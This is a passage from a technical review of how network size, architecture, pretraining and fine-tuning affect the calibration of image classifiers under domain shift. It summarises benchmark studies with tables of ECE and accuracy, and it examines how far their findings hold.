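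- In the second part, all networks use the same block, and only their widths differ. Each of five layers has 8, 16, 24, 32, 40, 48, 56 or 64 channels, which gives 8⁵ = 32,768 networks.

Each architecture comes in three trained versions, one for CIFAR-10, one for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet16-120, a set of ImageNet pictures from 120 classes shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. Tao and colleagues count all three versions in their total of 117,702 networks, which corresponds to 39,234 architectures.

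The effect of size depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, calibration got worse over the first few increases in size and then improved as the networks grew. On ImageNet16-120, it got worse with size. When all five layers had the same width, going from 8 to 64 channels changed ECE only modestly on CIFAR-10 but raised it from about 0.03 to 0.08 on ImageNet16-120.

That rise is too large to be explained by the small test set. With about 3,000 images in 15 equal bins, even a perfectly calibrated network with 50% accuracy would have a measured ECE of about 0.028. The narrowest networks may therefore have had almost no real calibration error, but the widest clearly had some.

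Tao and colleagues attribute the contrast between the datasets to their complexity. The limit on overconfidence may explain why complexity matters. CIFAR-10 is easy, so even modest networks can become nearly certain of their answers. After that, ECE falls with the error rate as networks grow. On the harder images, the narrow networks are probably still far from certain, and extra width raises their confidence faster than their accuracy.

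They also suggest that the earlier claim results from survivorship bias. Researchers publish and study networks that perform well, so they rarely see the small networks that are both inaccurate and badly calibrated. This is a fair concern about comparisons of well-known networks, but it doesn't apply to the depth and width series of Guo and colleagues, who chose the sizes themselves and trained each network. The results on ImageNet16-120 agree with theirs.

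### Does an architecture's calibration carry over to other datasets?

The same collection shows whether an architecture that is well calibrated on one dataset is also well calibrated on another. Tao and colleagues ranked the 6,466 architectures of the first part by ECE on each dataset and compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of pairs of architectures that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. A coefficient of 0.2 would mean that the rankings agree on 60% of pairs and disagree on 40%.

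Calibration rankings on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with those on CIFAR-100. They had no correlation with those on ImageNet16-120, and the correlation was negative among the 1,000 most accurate architectures. Rankings on the two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, were more strongly correlated. Tao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after fine-tuning eleven transformers on the same datasets. They advise against choosing an architecture for one task because it was well calibrated on another.

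This result limits, but does not refute, the suggestion by Minderer and colleagues that architecture largely determines calibration. The architectures in NATS-Bench resemble each other far more than a ViT resembles a ResNet, so their ranking depends on smaller differences and is more affected by noise. The experiment also trained a new network for each dataset. The weak correlation therefore applies to training the same architecture on new data, whereas domain shift involves testing an already trained network on new images of the same classes.

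Tao and colleagues found that among the 1,000 architectures that were most accurate on CIFAR-10, ECE on clean images correlated strongly with accuracy on corrupted images, including images with snow, shot noise and glass blur. ECE also correlated with accuracy on clean images, which may fully explain its correlation with robustness. Most of these correlations disappeared when they extended the comparison to the top 4,000 architectures.

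### Larger networks on clean ImageNet images

On full-sized ImageNet images, Minderer and colleagues found an effect in the same direction as in the ResNets on CIFAR-100, but much weaker. In most model families, the larger models were more accurate but had a slightly higher ECE after temperature scaling. Among the ViTs, for example, ECE rose by only 0.007 with a sevenfold increase in parameters.

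Sampling error inflates ECE more for less accurate networks, which within a family are the smaller ones, so it cannot have created this trend. The direction of the trend is therefore more certain than the figure of 0.007.

The two studies also measured different kinds of calibration error. Guo and colleagues plotted ECE before temperature scaling, when it consisted mostly of excess average confidence. Minderer and colleagues saw the trend most clearly after scaling had removed average overconfidence or underconfidence. The remaining error comes from confidence that is too high on some images and too low on others. The loss-based explanation gives little reason for this error to grow with network size.

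A larger network can have a higher ECE because it is underconfident rather than overconfident. In the survey by Vishniakov and colleagues, the ECE of the supervised ConvNeXts on clean images also rose with size, but these networks were slightly underconfident. The confidence of the larger ones was probably too low, whereas that of the ResNets on CIFAR-100 was too high. A user who mistakes one error for the other will adjust the confidence in the wrong direction.

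The ResNeXt-WSL family is an exception to the pattern. Its networks range from 88 to 829 million parameters, and the larger ones were both more accurate and better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues did not investigate why. These networks were among the worst calibrated in the survey for their accuracy, so they had more room to improve.

### Larger networks under corruption

On ImageNet-C, the relation between size and calibration reversed in most families. Classification error and ECE both tended to rise more slowly with corruption severity in larger networks, which had lower ECE than smaller ones at high severities. The reversal was clearest after Minderer and colleagues applied temperature scaling fitted on clean images. Without it, differences in average confidence between the networks partly hid the pattern.

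A simple reason is that larger networks lose less accuracy. On the curve given earlier for the ViTs on ImageNet-C, ECE is roughly 0.09 times the error rate. If a small ViT misclassifies 40% of a set of corrupted images and a large one 20%, the curve gives an ECE of 0.037 for the small one and 0.019 for the large one. Sampling error accounts for only a little of this difference, since it would produce a difference of about 0.004 between perfectly calibrated networks with these error rates and 400 images per bin.

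Because one curve covers several sizes, it also suggests that size improves calibration under corruption mainly by improving accuracy. If a large ViT had the same error rate as a small one tested on less corrupted images, the two would have about the same ECE. The reversal could therefore occur even if a large network's confidence scores were no better at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones.

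The supervised ConvNeXts in the survey by Vishniakov and colleagues show the same reversal on ImageNet-R. These results are without temperature scaling, so part of the reversal may come from the larger networks' initial underconfidence.

### Choosing between a larger and a smaller network

Someone who expects mostly clean images may have to choose between a large network with better accuracy and a small one with slightly better calibration. The cost comparison by Minderer and colleagues, described earlier, included two such BiT models, R152x4 with 936 million parameters and R50x1 with 26 million. R152x4 had an error rate 0.08 lower, while R50x1 had an ECE 0.009 lower.

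Let $r$ be the share of images on which the system declines to answer, $e_r$ the error rate on the rest, $c_a$ the cost of declining and $c_m$ the cost of a mistake. The average cost per image is then

$$r\,c_a + (1-r)\,e_r\,c_m.$$

The larger BiT had a lower cost at every cost ratio $r$ tested, except very high ones. In most cases, a BiT with longer pretraining also had a lower cost than one with shorter pretraining.

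This supports choosing the larger network, but it is a weak test of whether calibration matters. Both networks decline to answer the same share of images, so the first term is equal and the lower-cost network is the one that makes fewer errors on the images it answers. That depends on its accuracy and how well its confidence ranks the images, not on whether a confidence of 0.8 means that 80% of predictions are correct. With a fixed confidence cut-off, an overconfident network would pass too few images to a doctor, and this comparison would not show the resulting cost.

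### More pretraining data

Large networks usually also have more pretraining, which could hide or exaggerate the effect of size. Minderer and colleagues therefore compared BiTs of two sizes after pretraining on three datasets. They then trained every network on ImageNet, and the table gives the networks' ECE on clean ImageNet images after temperature scaling.

| Pretraining data | Images | R50x1 (26 million parameters) | R101x3 (388 million parameters) |
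|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| ImageNet-21K | 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| JFT-300 (labelled images) | 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

The smaller network's ECE hardly changed, although the largest dataset had more than 200 times as many images as the smallest. The ECE of the larger network, R101x3, varied more, but not steadily with the amount of data, and it was higher than the smaller network's in all three rows. The gap was smallest with 300 million images, as the overfitting explanation predicts, but it was largest with 12.8 million, not with the smallest dataset, so the table gives that explanation little support.

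The released networks that saw more images had also trained for longer. To separate the two effects, Minderer and colleagues pretrained new BiT networks on samples of different sizes from JFT-300 and ImageNet-21K with the number of training steps fixed, then varied the number of steps with the data fixed. Each network had its own complete learning-rate schedule. The number of images had no consistent effect on ECE. Longer pretraining made the networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. In one comparison of two R101x3 networks, the longer-trained one had a lower error rate (17.6% versus 23.2%) but a higher ECE (0.028 versus 0.019).

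On clean images, longer pretraining therefore had much the same effect as using a larger network. Neither made a BiT as well calibrated as a ViT of equal accuracy.

### Pretraining compared with none

Roschewitz and colleagues seemed to reach a different conclusion, that pretraining clearly improves calibration. For each of their eight tasks, they trained six architectures from scratch: two ResNets, an EfficientNet, a MobileNet, a ViT-Base and a small ConvNeXt. They also fine-tuned the image encoders of four foundation models: CLIP and SigLIP, which had learned from images and text, and DINOv2 and MAE, which had learned from images alone. For the four medical tasks, they added the encoder of BioMedCLIP, which had learned from biomedical images and text. They trained each network with five different losses.

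For the natural shifts, networks trained to grade eye disease on one collection of retinal photographs were tested on two collections from other countries, and networks trained on photographs of everyday objects were tested on clip art, paintings and sketches. Several of these shifts changed how common each class was as well as how the images looked, so they are broader than domain shift in the strict sense.

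On shifted images, the fine-tuned networks' advantage was especially clear in the Brier score, which also reflects their higher accuracy, but it appeared in ECE too. Since foundation models tend to be large, Roschewitz and colleagues also compared networks of different sizes. They concluded that the improvement came from pretraining rather than from having more parameters.

The conclusion about size is plausible, because the networks trained from scratch included a ViT-Base, which is about as large as the DINOv2 and MAE encoders. Architecture may still have affected the overall averages, because four of the six designs trained from scratch were older convolutional networks, while at least three of the pretrained encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) use transformers.

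The results for BiT do not contradict this finding, because the two experiments compared different things.

| | BiT comparison | Eight-task comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Least pretraining | 1.3 million ImageNet images | None |
| Most pretraining | 300 million labelled images | Foundation models, mostly trained without class labels |
| Images for the final task | About 1.3 million | 35,000 to 272,000 in seven of the tasks |
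| Test images | Clean | Clean and shifted |
| Effect of pretraining on ECE | None consistent | Lower ECE |

The most important difference is probably the amount of data for the final task. Every BiT model trained on more than a million ImageNet images, whatever its pretraining data. A network trained from scratch on only 35,000 retinal photographs can fit them closely and still make many mistakes on new ones. This situation produced severe overconfidence on CIFAR-100. Pretraining gives the network useful features before it trains on those photographs. This would explain why pretraining improved calibration even on clean images in the eight tasks but not on ImageNet.

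Minderer and colleagues used only clean test images to measure the effect of pretraining on their BiTs, so they could have missed a benefit under shift like the one Pinto and colleagues found for ConvNeXt-B.

Temperature scaling, which removes differences in average confidence, is a less likely explanation. The BiT figures come from scaled networks, but the fine-tuned networks in the eight tasks kept their advantage after recalibration. The kind of pretraining may also matter, since BiT learned from class labels and most of the foundation models did not. To separate these explanations, researchers could fine-tune the same pretrained networks on different amounts of task data and compare them with networks trained from scratch on the same images.

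## Fine-tuning studies on other image domains and tasks

Most ImageNet surveys tested networks on the classes they had learned in their original training. Developers more often fine-tune a pretrained network on their own task and then use it on images from a source missing from the training data, such as another hospital or city. Several studies have measured calibration in roughly this situation. Larger and more accurate networks still tended to be better calibrated under shift on paintings and clip art, but this pattern was inconsistent over a wider range of tasks and did not appear in street scenes.

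In these studies, every network learns the final task from the same images and by much the same procedure. Differences in the last stage of training therefore matter less than in surveys of released models, but the networks still differ in pretraining.

### One hundred networks on a withheld domain

Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, compared 100 networks with 3 million to about 600 million parameters. They took the networks from the timm library, mostly choosing ones pretrained on ImageNet-1K or on larger ImageNet collections of 12 to 14 million images. They avoided networks pretrained on billions of web images because those images might include pictures like those in the test sets.

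The main tests used five image datasets, each divided into several domains. Four come from DomainBed, a benchmark for generalisation to new domains, and the fifth, Camelyon17, comes from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice.

| Collection | Domains | Images | Classes | Withheld domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 9,991 | 7 | Art |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 15,588 | 65 | Art |
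| DomainNet | Six styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 586,575 | 345 | Clip art |
| VLCS | Photographs from four older datasets | 10,729 | 5 | One of the datasets |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue images from five hospitals | 455,954 | 2 | One hospital |

Each network trained for 5,000 steps on the remaining domains. Naganuma and colleagues tried eight learning rates and three weight decay strengths, then kept the version with the highest accuracy on validation images from the training domains. They did not use the withheld domain or calibration to choose it.

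On PACS, classification error and ECE on the withheld art images both fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. The trends on OfficeHome, DomainNet and VLCS were similar. Networks pretrained on more images also tended to have lower error and lower ECE. On Camelyon17, every network was more than 90% accurate and had an ECE near zero, so the networks differed little, although larger ones still tended to do slightly better. A related measure that uses bins with equal numbers of images gave nearly the same values as ECE.

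Naganuma and colleagues report ECE only in graphs, but their accuracy numbers help explain why ECE fell. The table gives accuracy on validation images from the training domains, then on the held-out domain, averaged over three runs with a fixed learning rate. All six networks were pretrained only on ImageNet-1K.

| Network | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.5%, 82.8% | 89.0%, 60.5% | 52.1%, 57.0% | 85.3%, 73.9% |
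| ResNet-152 | 96.5%, 89.2% | 90.0%, 65.4% | 55.4%, 59.8% | 84.6%, 73.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 97.7%, 92.6% | 92.3%, 76.2% | 63.3%, 68.4% | 87.5%, 79.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 97.8%, 93.5% | 92.4%, 77.2% | 64.0%, 69.5% | 87.1%, 77.9% |
| ViT-S | 94.7%, 84.9% | 90.2%, 63.9% | 56.0%, 59.1% | 86.6%, 77.7% |
| ViT-B | 95.7%, 87.0% | 90.9%, 69.9% | 59.8%, 64.2% | 85.7%, 77.7% |

ResNet-50 misclassified 17.2% of the art images in PACS, while ConvNeXt-B misclassified only 6.5%. ConvNeXt-B would therefore probably have the lower ECE even if its confidence adapted no better to unfamiliar images. We can't tell whether its confidence adapted better without signed confidence gaps.

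Two of the collections provide limited evidence. On DomainNet, all six networks were more accurate on the withheld clip art than on the training domains, probably because the training domains include very difficult images such as infographics. The test therefore measures calibration on an unfamiliar style, but not on harder images. On VLCS, the larger network of each pair was no more accurate than the smaller one, so the accuracy trend across all 100 networks may come mainly from differences between network families.

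The table also does not support a general advantage for transformers. ConvNeXt-B was five to seven points more accurate than ViT-B on three of the four held-out domains and about equally accurate on the fourth. ViT-B was slightly less accurate than ResNet-152 on PACS. However, a large ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K reached 96.7% accuracy on PACS and 87.4% on OfficeHome.

Naganuma and colleagues contrast their results on network size with those of Guo and colleagues, but the two findings are compatible because Guo and colleagues did not test shifted images.

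A second interpretation, that larger networks may generalise better partly because they learn stable features, goes further than the evidence. Naganuma and colleagues suggest it because Wald and colleagues linked calibration across domains to reliance on such features. But a low ECE on a single withheld domain does not meet the conditions of Wald and colleagues' theorem, and a network can achieve it simply by making few mistakes.

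### Good ImageNet networks that transferred poorly

After fine-tuning, EfficientNets were less accurate on withheld domains than their ImageNet accuracy would suggest, and their calibration there was also poor. Naganuma and colleagues suspect that the networks' design fits ImageNet too closely, because it came from an automatic search that maximised validation accuracy.

Training methods had a similar effect. Three newer recipes for ResNets raised ImageNet accuracy but often lowered accuracy on withheld domains after fine-tuning, and they did not consistently improve ECE. A fourth recipe improved accuracy on both ImageNet and the withheld domains.

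On ImageNet-A and the other shifted ImageNet sets, the EfficientNets and the retrained ResNets performed as expected from their ordinary ImageNet accuracy, so none of this was visible there. Developers therefore can't rely on those sets to identify the network that will transfer best when fine-tuned.

Three CLIP networks that Naganuma and colleagues tested without fine-tuning also broke the pattern. Their accuracy was nearly comparable to that of the other networks, but their ECE rose with the size of the image encoder. Three networks are too few to establish a trend, and these also differed in architecture, with one ViT and two ResNets.

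### Why the MLP-Mixers did worse than in the 2021 survey

Naganuma and colleagues mention two exceptions to the general advantage of larger networks, VGGs and MLP-Mixers, but do not explain them. VGG is an older convolutional design with many parameters for its accuracy. VGG-19 has 144 million parameters and reaches 72.4% on ImageNet, while a ConvNeXt with 29 million reaches 82.7%. The four VGGs have between 133 and 144 million parameters, a range too narrow to show an effect of size.

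The Mixers' results are more surprising, because Mixers were among the best calibrated networks in the survey by Minderer and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the amount of pretraining data. All four Mixers in that survey were pretrained on at least 300 million labelled images, whereas the two here were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million. Mixers need a lot of pretraining data to avoid overfitting.

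The two Mixers' results on ImageNet support this explanation. The smaller Mixer (60 million parameters) had 76.6% accuracy, while the larger one (208 million) had only 72.1%. The larger network was already worse before fine-tuning, which is enough to explain its poor results on other domains. These results are weak evidence about Mixers in general, because with only two networks we can't separate the effect of size from a flaw in one set of weights.

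The fine-tuning method may have contributed. Naganuma and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent by default, and also tried the original optimiser for networks pretrained with a different one. They give EfficientNets, ConvNeXts and ViTs as examples of these networks, so the Mixers may have been fine-tuned only with stochastic gradient descent.

### Accuracy and calibration across 172 dataset pairs

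In 2022, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues examined a much wider range of tasks in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine architectures: three convolutional networks, three transformers, and three built mainly from MLPs, including the Mixer. They paired 36 datasets in 172 ways, training on one dataset and testing under shift on another with the same classes. The datasets cover drawings, car interiors, animals caught by wildlife cameras, and satellite images. They also varied the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the augmentation and the number of training images, and in some runs they trained only the last layer.

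Accuracy on ordinary images was the best single predictor of accuracy on shifted images. A factor analysis, which explains many correlated measurements with a few underlying quantities, placed accuracy and NLL on ordinary images largely in one factor and calibration error (ECE) in another. ECE was therefore largely independent of classification error over the whole collection, although the two were correlated on ordinary images.

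Under shift, the correlation between calibration and accuracy changed sign from task to task. It was strongly positive on the wildlife cameras and strongly negative on a set of satellite images. Calibration on several additional domains did not reliably indicate accuracy either. It was associated with higher accuracy on OfficeHome but lower accuracy on DomainNet. This limits how far the theory of Wald and colleagues applies in practice.

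Wenzel and colleagues also tested how well each measure on ordinary images predicts the same measure on shifted ones. Of these measures, ECE on shifted images was the hardest to predict. ECE on artificially corrupted images predicted it better, and ECE on images from another real domain predicted it best. Labelled data from even one extra domain is therefore worth using to check calibration.

This seems to contradict Minderer and colleagues, who found that the best networks on ImageNet were also the best on its shifted versions. One reason may be that ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on those versions unusually well. Wenzel and colleagues found that the two rose together almost perfectly, while their own tasks produced four different patterns. In some pairs of datasets, accuracy on ordinary and shifted images rose together. In others, networks with nearly identical accuracy on ordinary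 images differed widely under shift, all networks failed under shift, or the two accuracies had no clear relation.

Such patterns would weaken any link between clean and shifted ECE. If every network classifies nearly all the ordinary images correctly, their ECEs are probably all small, and the ranking depends largely on chance. If every network misclassifies nearly all the shifted images, ECE is almost equal to mean confidence, so the network that is least confident in general scores best, whether or not its confidence dropped in response to the shift.

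The results by architecture cover accuracy but not ECE. The table gives the average error for five of the nine architectures.

| Architecture | Error on ordinary images | Error on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT (transformer) | 10.1% | 36.4% |
| Swin (transformer) | 11.1% | 37.1% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 12.4% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 12.4% | 40.6% |
| MLP-Mixer | 14.2% | 42.5% |

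ViT-B and ResNet-50 had the same error on ordinary images, but the ViT's error under shift was modestly lower, by 2.2 points. Without ECE by architecture, we can't tell whether it was also better calibrated. The Mixer lost about as much accuracy under shift as the ResNet but started from a higher error. It had the second-highest error of the nine networks even though all of them used Adam, so the optimiser probably isn't the whole reason for the Mixers' poor results in the other study.

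### Street scenes, pixel by pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel of an image. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether newer network designs are more reliable at this task under domain shift. All the networks had been trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from 50 European cities in daylight and mostly good weather. The paper tested them on other Cityscapes images, on IDD (streets in and around Hyderabad and Bangalore) and on ACDC (fog, rain, snow and night).

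A segmentation network usually consists of an encoder, often a pretrained classifier, and a decoder that uses the encoder's output to predict a class for each pixel. The older networks had ResNet encoders with 18, 50 or 101 layers. The newer ones were ConvNeXt-L, six sizes of a transformer called SegFormer, and SETR and Segmenter, which both use a large ViT as the encoder. Each was trained as its developers recommended.

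The usual measure of accuracy here is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, researchers divide the number of pixels that both the network and the correct labelling assign to the class by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mIoU is the average of these ratios over the classes, and the error is 100% minus the mIoU.

De Jorge and colleagues found that newer networks were much more robust than ResNets but no better calibrated. From Cityscapes to ACDC, segmentation error roughly doubled for the newer networks and roughly tripled for the ResNets, while ECE grew by a factor of about 40 for all of them. ECE was below about 0.02 on Cityscapes, roughly 0.03 to 0.07 on IDD, and roughly 0.16 to 0.22 on ACDC. Three ways of measuring calibration error gave similar conclusions. There was no clear relation between mIoU and ECE on any of the three test sets, and no family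 of networks was best on both.

The factor of 40 makes the miscalibration look worse than it is, because it compares each network with the best-calibrated one on Cityscapes, whose ECE was about 0.005. An ECE of 0.20 is still a serious error, and the newer networks showed it too.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of average, because mIoU weights every class equally while ECE weights every pixel equally. A network can therefore gain a lot of mIoU by recognising rare classes such as bicycles, but roads, buildings and sky dominate its ECE. A newer network may handle small objects in fog far better than a ResNet while misclassifying about as many pixels overall. Its ECE would then be no lower, even though calibration still followed per-pixel accuracy. Reporting per-pixel accuracy would show how much of the disagreement with the ImageNet surveys comes from this difference in averaging.

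Other results are more favourable to the newer designs. PRR measures how well low confidence identifies errors. The ResNets had the higher PRR on Cityscapes, but the newer networks had the higher PRR on ACDC, although their confidence was about as inflated as the ResNets'. Confidence was less useful for recognising that a whole image came from an unfamiliar place or kind of weather. Networks with a higher mIoU tended to do worse at this, and a small ResNet-18 did best.

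Temperature scaling fitted on Cityscapes images improved calibration on Cityscapes but made little difference on IDD and ACDC. After scaling, the more robust transformers were also better calibrated. The better calibrated ResNets were generally less robust, and ConvNeXt was worse calibrated than other networks with a similar mIoU.

De Jorge and colleagues then tried two methods that choose the temperature according to the image. The first sorts the held-out images into 16 groups, fits one temperature per group and gives each new image the temperature of the nearest group. It helped little when the held-out images came only from Cityscapes, because none of the groups resembled a foggy or dark street. The second, local temperature scaling, trains a small network to predict a temperature for every pixel. Although trained only on Cityscapes, it clearly reduced ECE on ACDC, and for some networks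 it reduced ECE more than a single temperature fitted on ACDC itself. It also raised the PRR on ACDC.

### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

In a 2026 study of satellite and aerial images, Lehmann and colleagues froze each pretrained network, or encoder, and trained only a linear classifier on top of it. This isolates the encoder's contribution, but the results may not apply to networks fully fine-tuned on the task.

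They tested the 16 encoders on four classification datasets and simulated domain shift with artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur, each at five severities. The table gives ECE without recalibration, averaged over the datasets, for clean images and for each type of shift at severity 3.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Cloud | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.9% | 0.030 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
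| ViT-B/16 | 83.5% | 0.024 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| ViT-L/16 | 87.0% | 0.020 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 85.4% | 0.048 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Swin-T | 83.5% | 0.064 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Mean of eight satellite and aerial encoders | 84.7% | 0.034 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

Neither ViT nor ConvNeXt was consistently better calibrated. ViT-L had the lowest ECE on clean and blurred images, but ConvNeXt-L had a much lower ECE than ViT-L under noise. Under the heaviest cloud, ViT-L was better again, with an ECE of 0.35 compared with 0.52 for ConvNeXt-L. The models differ in more than architecture, since the ViT was pretrained with class labels and the ConvNeXt on images without labels. The larger ViT had a lower ECE than the smaller one at every severity of cloud, which agrees with the ImageNet results on model size.

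The ranking by clean ECE barely predicted the ranking by ECE under cloud. At severity 3, Kendall's coefficient between the two was 0.07, which means that only about 54% of pairs were in the same order in both, compared with 50% by chance. For accuracy, the coefficient was 0.39, or about 70% of pairs. Under noise, however, accuracy rankings were no more stable, with a coefficient of 0.05.

Some of this instability probably comes from the clean ranking. Fourteen of the 16 encoders had a clean ECE between 0.020 and 0.048, and three of the four test sets contain only about 1,000 images, so chance could easily change the encoders' order. The differences under cloud were larger and more consistent, and the rankings at severities 3 and 5 correlated with a coefficient of 0.72. Developers should therefore test calibration on some kind of degraded image, even if its severity doesn't match that of the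 images the network will process in use.

An encoder with a low ECE on clean images can still be badly calibrated under domain shift. One encoder used untrained convolutional filters, so it was only 73.9% accurate, but its clean ECE of 0.039 was typical of the group. Its ECE was 0.65 under cloud at severity 3.

Swin-T shows the opposite pattern, with the highest ECE of all 16 encoders on clean images and the lowest under cloud from severity 2 onwards. It was probably underconfident on clean images, like the newer ImageNet networks of Hekler and colleagues, so that the cloud cancelled part of its error. Temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images per dataset supports this interpretation, because it raised Swin-T's ECE at severity 3 by 0.069, as it would if it had increased the network's confidence.

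For most encoders, temperature scaling on clean images made little difference to calibration under cloud. At severity 3, it raised the mean ECE of the satellite and aerial encoders from 0.400 to 0.403 and that of the encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs from 0.241 to 0.251. The temperature was fitted only to clean images, on which these classifiers were already close to calibrated, so it could not correct the much larger overconfidence under cloud.

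Averaging the outputs of five separately trained classifiers helped some of the satellite encoders considerably, but at severity 3 it changed the ECE of the ResNets, ViTs, ConvNeXt and Swin by no more than 0.03. The Gaussian-process classifier that tripled ECE on clean images reduced overconfidence the most under severe cloud.

Passing uncertain cases to a person would not have solved the problem either. On clean images, setting aside the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the rest. Under heavy cloud, this barely helped, because the classifiers often assigned as much confidence to wrong predictions as to correct ones.

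Lehmann and colleagues also tested segmentation on five datasets with noise and blur. From clean images to the highest severity, the ECE of encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs grew by a factor of 3.5 under blur and 7.3 under noise, compared with 4.8 and 8.3 for the satellite and aerial encoders. Under noise, rankings by mIoU became almost as unstable as rankings by ECE, so the results gave no sign that accuracy is generally more predictable than calibration.

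### Fine-tuning settings and small datasets

The fine-tuning method can affect calibration as much as the choice of network. Wenzel and colleagues compared fine-tuning on the full datasets with and without extra image augmentation. Augmentation lowered ECE by about 0.004 on ordinary images and about 0.025 on shifted images. If one architecture in a comparison received stronger augmentation, a difference in calibration could therefore be due to the augmentation rather than the architecture.

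The effect of weight decay is less clear. Naganuma and colleagues report in one place that stronger weight decay during fine-tuning improved ECE but somewhat reduced accuracy on PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet. Elsewhere they report no clear trend in ECE. They selected settings by accuracy, so two networks with nearly the same validation accuracy could differ in weight decay and confidence. Selecting by NLL instead would take calibration into account without using the withheld domain.

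Wenzel and colleagues also warn that differences in pretraining probably still affect the results after fine-tuning, so they draw no firm conclusion about the effect of architecture.

Small datasets also increase the risk of overfitting, which produced severe overconfidence in the experiments on CIFAR-100. Naganuma and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps on both PACS and DomainNet, although DomainNet is nearly 60 times the size. Their networks therefore trained on each PACS image many more times than on each DomainNet image, and larger or better pretrained networks may have an advantage partly because they overfit less under this repetition. Small datasets also increase sampling error. PACS has about 2,500 images per domain on average, so small differences in ECE between networks on a single withheld domain are unreliable.

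Lehmann and colleagues measured the effect of dataset size by training their linear classifiers on between 1% and 75% of the available images. Calibration was worst with the least data. The encoders' accuracy rankings at 1% and 75% were fairly similar, with a Kendall's coefficient of 0.75, but the coefficient for their ECE rankings was only 0.28, a difference too large to come from random variation between runs. The best calibrated encoder for a developer with few labelled images may therefore not be the best for one with many, even with the same task and no domain shift.

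## Tests on subsets of ImageNet classes

Some tests use a subset of ImageNet's classes, and others merge the classes into a few dozen broader ones. Either change affects a network's confidence even when the images stay the same, so ECE values from these tests are hard to compare with those from tests on all the classes. One of the studies also tests whether a given loss of accuracy always produces the same degree of overconfidence.

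### Scoring 1,000-class networks on 200 classes

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each contain 200 classes, but the networks that researchers test on them output scores for all 1,000. Minderer and colleagues followed the usual practice of keeping only the 200 relevant scores and computing probabilities from those. This has the same effect as dividing each remaining probability by their total. If $p_k$ is the original probability of class $k$ and $S$ is the set of 200 classes, the new probability is

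$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j}.$$

Suppose a network assigns 0.50 to its top-ranked class, which is one of the 200, and a total of 0.30 to classes outside the 200. Restricting the scores to the 200 classes and renormalising them leaves the prediction unchanged but raises its confidence to 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71. If 60% of such predictions are correct, the network is underconfident by 0.10 with all 1,000 scores and overconfident by 0.11 with 200. When an excluded class ranks first, the restriction also changes the prediction. The original prediction was wrong, so the change cannot lower accuracy on these images.

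The practice is correct for a network that meets the stricter definition of calibration, which covers the probabilities of all classes. For such a network, a share $p_k$ of the images that receive the same set of probabilities belongs to class $k$. If we keep only the images from the 200 classes, that share rises to exactly $p'_k$. Using all 1,000 scores on those images would make the network look underconfident.

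Top-label calibration gives no such guarantee, because it doesn't constrain how a network divides the remaining probability. Two networks might both have a confidence of 0.90. If one puts the other 0.10 on a single similar class among the 200, its confidence stays at 0.90. If the other spreads its 0.10 evenly over the remaining 999 classes, as label smoothing encourages, its confidence rises to 0.98. The choice of scores can therefore affect the ranking of networks as well as their ECE.

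ImageNet-R differs from the full validation set in image style, mix of classes and number of classes scored. A cleaner comparison would use ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, scored in the same way. If a network is underconfident, dropping the other 800 classes may bring its confidence closer to its accuracy even when the images stay the same. If Vishniakov and colleagues scored ImageNet-R in the usual way, on only its 200 classes, this could explain part of the fall in ECE they saw in larger ConvNeXts. A temperature fitted on 1,000 classes may also be wrong for 200, because removing classes may not raise confidence and accuracy by the same amount.

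### Broad classes with new subtypes

Tao and colleagues trained a network specifically for their 120-class subset, which avoids scores for classes outside it. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) used five image collections to train networks to recognise broad classes such as "dog" and test them on subtypes absent from training, such as unfamiliar breeds.

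| Collection | Broad classes | Seen subtypes | Unseen subtypes | Training images | Test images of unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 25 | 383 | 3,872 | about 489,000 | 7,500 |
| Living-17 | 17 | 34 | 34 | 39,780 | 1,700 |
| Nonliving-26 | 26 | 52 | 52 | 60,108 | 2,600 |
| iNaturalist | 25 | 3,427 | 3,427 | 171,000 | 34,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 30,000 | 4,000 |

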